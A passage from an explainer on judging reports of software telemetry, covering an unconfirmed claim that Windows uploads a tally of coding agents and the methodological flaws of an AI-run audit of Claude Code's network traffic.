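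Li's report, Segments.SubCohorts, could be confused with Segments.Cohorts, an event that reports whether someone is a developer. Segments.SubCohorts is labeled optional, while Segments.Cohorts is on Microsoft's list of required diagnostic data. Microsoft hasn't said whether the two are connected. Turning off optional data should stop Segments.SubCohorts but not Segments.Cohorts, though Li didn't publish a test with the setting off. People with Windows Home or Pro can't turn off required data.

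Anyone who dislikes the idea of this upload can turn off "Send optional diagnostic data" in the Windows privacy settings without waiting for proof that it happens. It takes a minute, and Microsoft says the computer will work normally and be just as secure. Someone who wants to check the finding first can install Microsoft's Diagnostic Data Viewer, turn on data viewing, use a coding agent for a few days and then look for Segments.SubCohorts in the viewer. As of 22 November, nobody had publicly reported trying this.

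### Common mistakes

A domain name, or the lack of one, doesn't show what a program sent, though people often treat it as evidence. vijaychauhanseo saw Claude Code connect to 160.79.104.10, found no hostname for the address, and called the destination "unknown". Many servers have no hostname, and this address is in a range that Anthropic publishes for its own service. Even a connection to an advertising company wouldn't have shown what Claude Code sent there.

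Another mistake is to ask a chatbot what its application collects. The model receives the text the client gives it, but has no access to the client's telemetry, the client's upload queue or the vendor's storage. Its answer may come from an old privacy policy or be invented. A chatbot might say that it can't see the user's files, because none are in the conversation, while the application is uploading them separately. A coding agent can do better if the user asks it to search the program's files and logs, but the evidence is then what it finds there, so the user should read the lines it quotes.

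People also repeat results from old versions, or combine results from several versions as if they described one. vijaychauhanseo's audit mixes findings from Claude Code 2.1.85 and 2.0.29. It reports that the client sends Anthropic the first 20 characters of the system prompt (the model's standing instructions), along with the prompt's length and hash, but this finding comes from the code of the older version, 2.0.29.

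An AI ran that audit in a loop, which vijaychauhanseo says cost $1 to $4. At that price, anyone can produce a long, confident report with mistakes that may be hard to see. In one experiment, Claude Code's request to the model was 115,422 bytes in normal use and 17,401 bytes with the "--bare" option. The audit attributes the 98 KB difference to the user's CLAUDE.md file and other local context. But "--bare" also cut the number of tools from 45 to 3, which shrinks the request because the client has to describe every tool to the model. The measurements may be right, but they don't show how much of the 98 KB came from CLAUDE.md. A proper control would have removed only that file.

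The audit also presents some dormant code as alarming, including components for the microphone and the screen. A "verified" label on such code doesn't mean it ever ran.

Summaries can make a finding sound more certain than it is. Hermes (2026), in *MissionControlAggregator*, states as fact that Windows uploads the tally of coding tools. A machine apparently wrote this summary, since the author's page has the address "hermes-bot" and the text calls coding agents "my kind". *Windows 11 surveille et recueille discrètement des données sur les agents IA*, in French, also says that the data reaches Microsoft's servers. But both repeat Li's claim, and only someone who compared that claim with the evidence would have noticed the gap. August (2026), in *Coding On Windows?*, was more careful, writing that Windows "seems to be phoning home" and recommending that people read the original before judging.

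### False reassurance

The same eight checks apply to a report that finds no user data being sent. It needs to name the exact version tested and include a control run and enough varied runs to make a missed transmission unlikely.

Some common reassurances are true but answer a different question:

| Reassurance | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| "The connection does nothing at the moment" | What it does once the user installs an extension |
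| "The feature is off by default" | Whether the vendor can turn it on remotely |
| "The report contains no source code" | What the same program sends in its other reports |
| "Other companies do this too" | Whether users knew about it or agreed to it |
| "Nobody has confirmed the finding" | Whether anyone has tried |

The third applies to Windows. Li's report contained only yes-or-no marks, but Microsoft warns that its optional crash data can include parts of a file that was open when the problem occurred. For someone with confidential code, that is a more serious risk than a record that Codex ran.

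A vendor's explanation can also be correct but leave open what the software sends. TechRadar's *Is Windows 11 spying on you via a new background process?* describes a viral post's claim that a Windows process was sending data to Microsoft every 15 minutes. Scott Hanselman, a vice-president at Microsoft, replied that the process wasn't new and that Windows used it to diagnose slow performance. His reply is a good reason to doubt that the process was a secret surveillance tool, but someone would still have to record its traffic to find out what it sends and how often.
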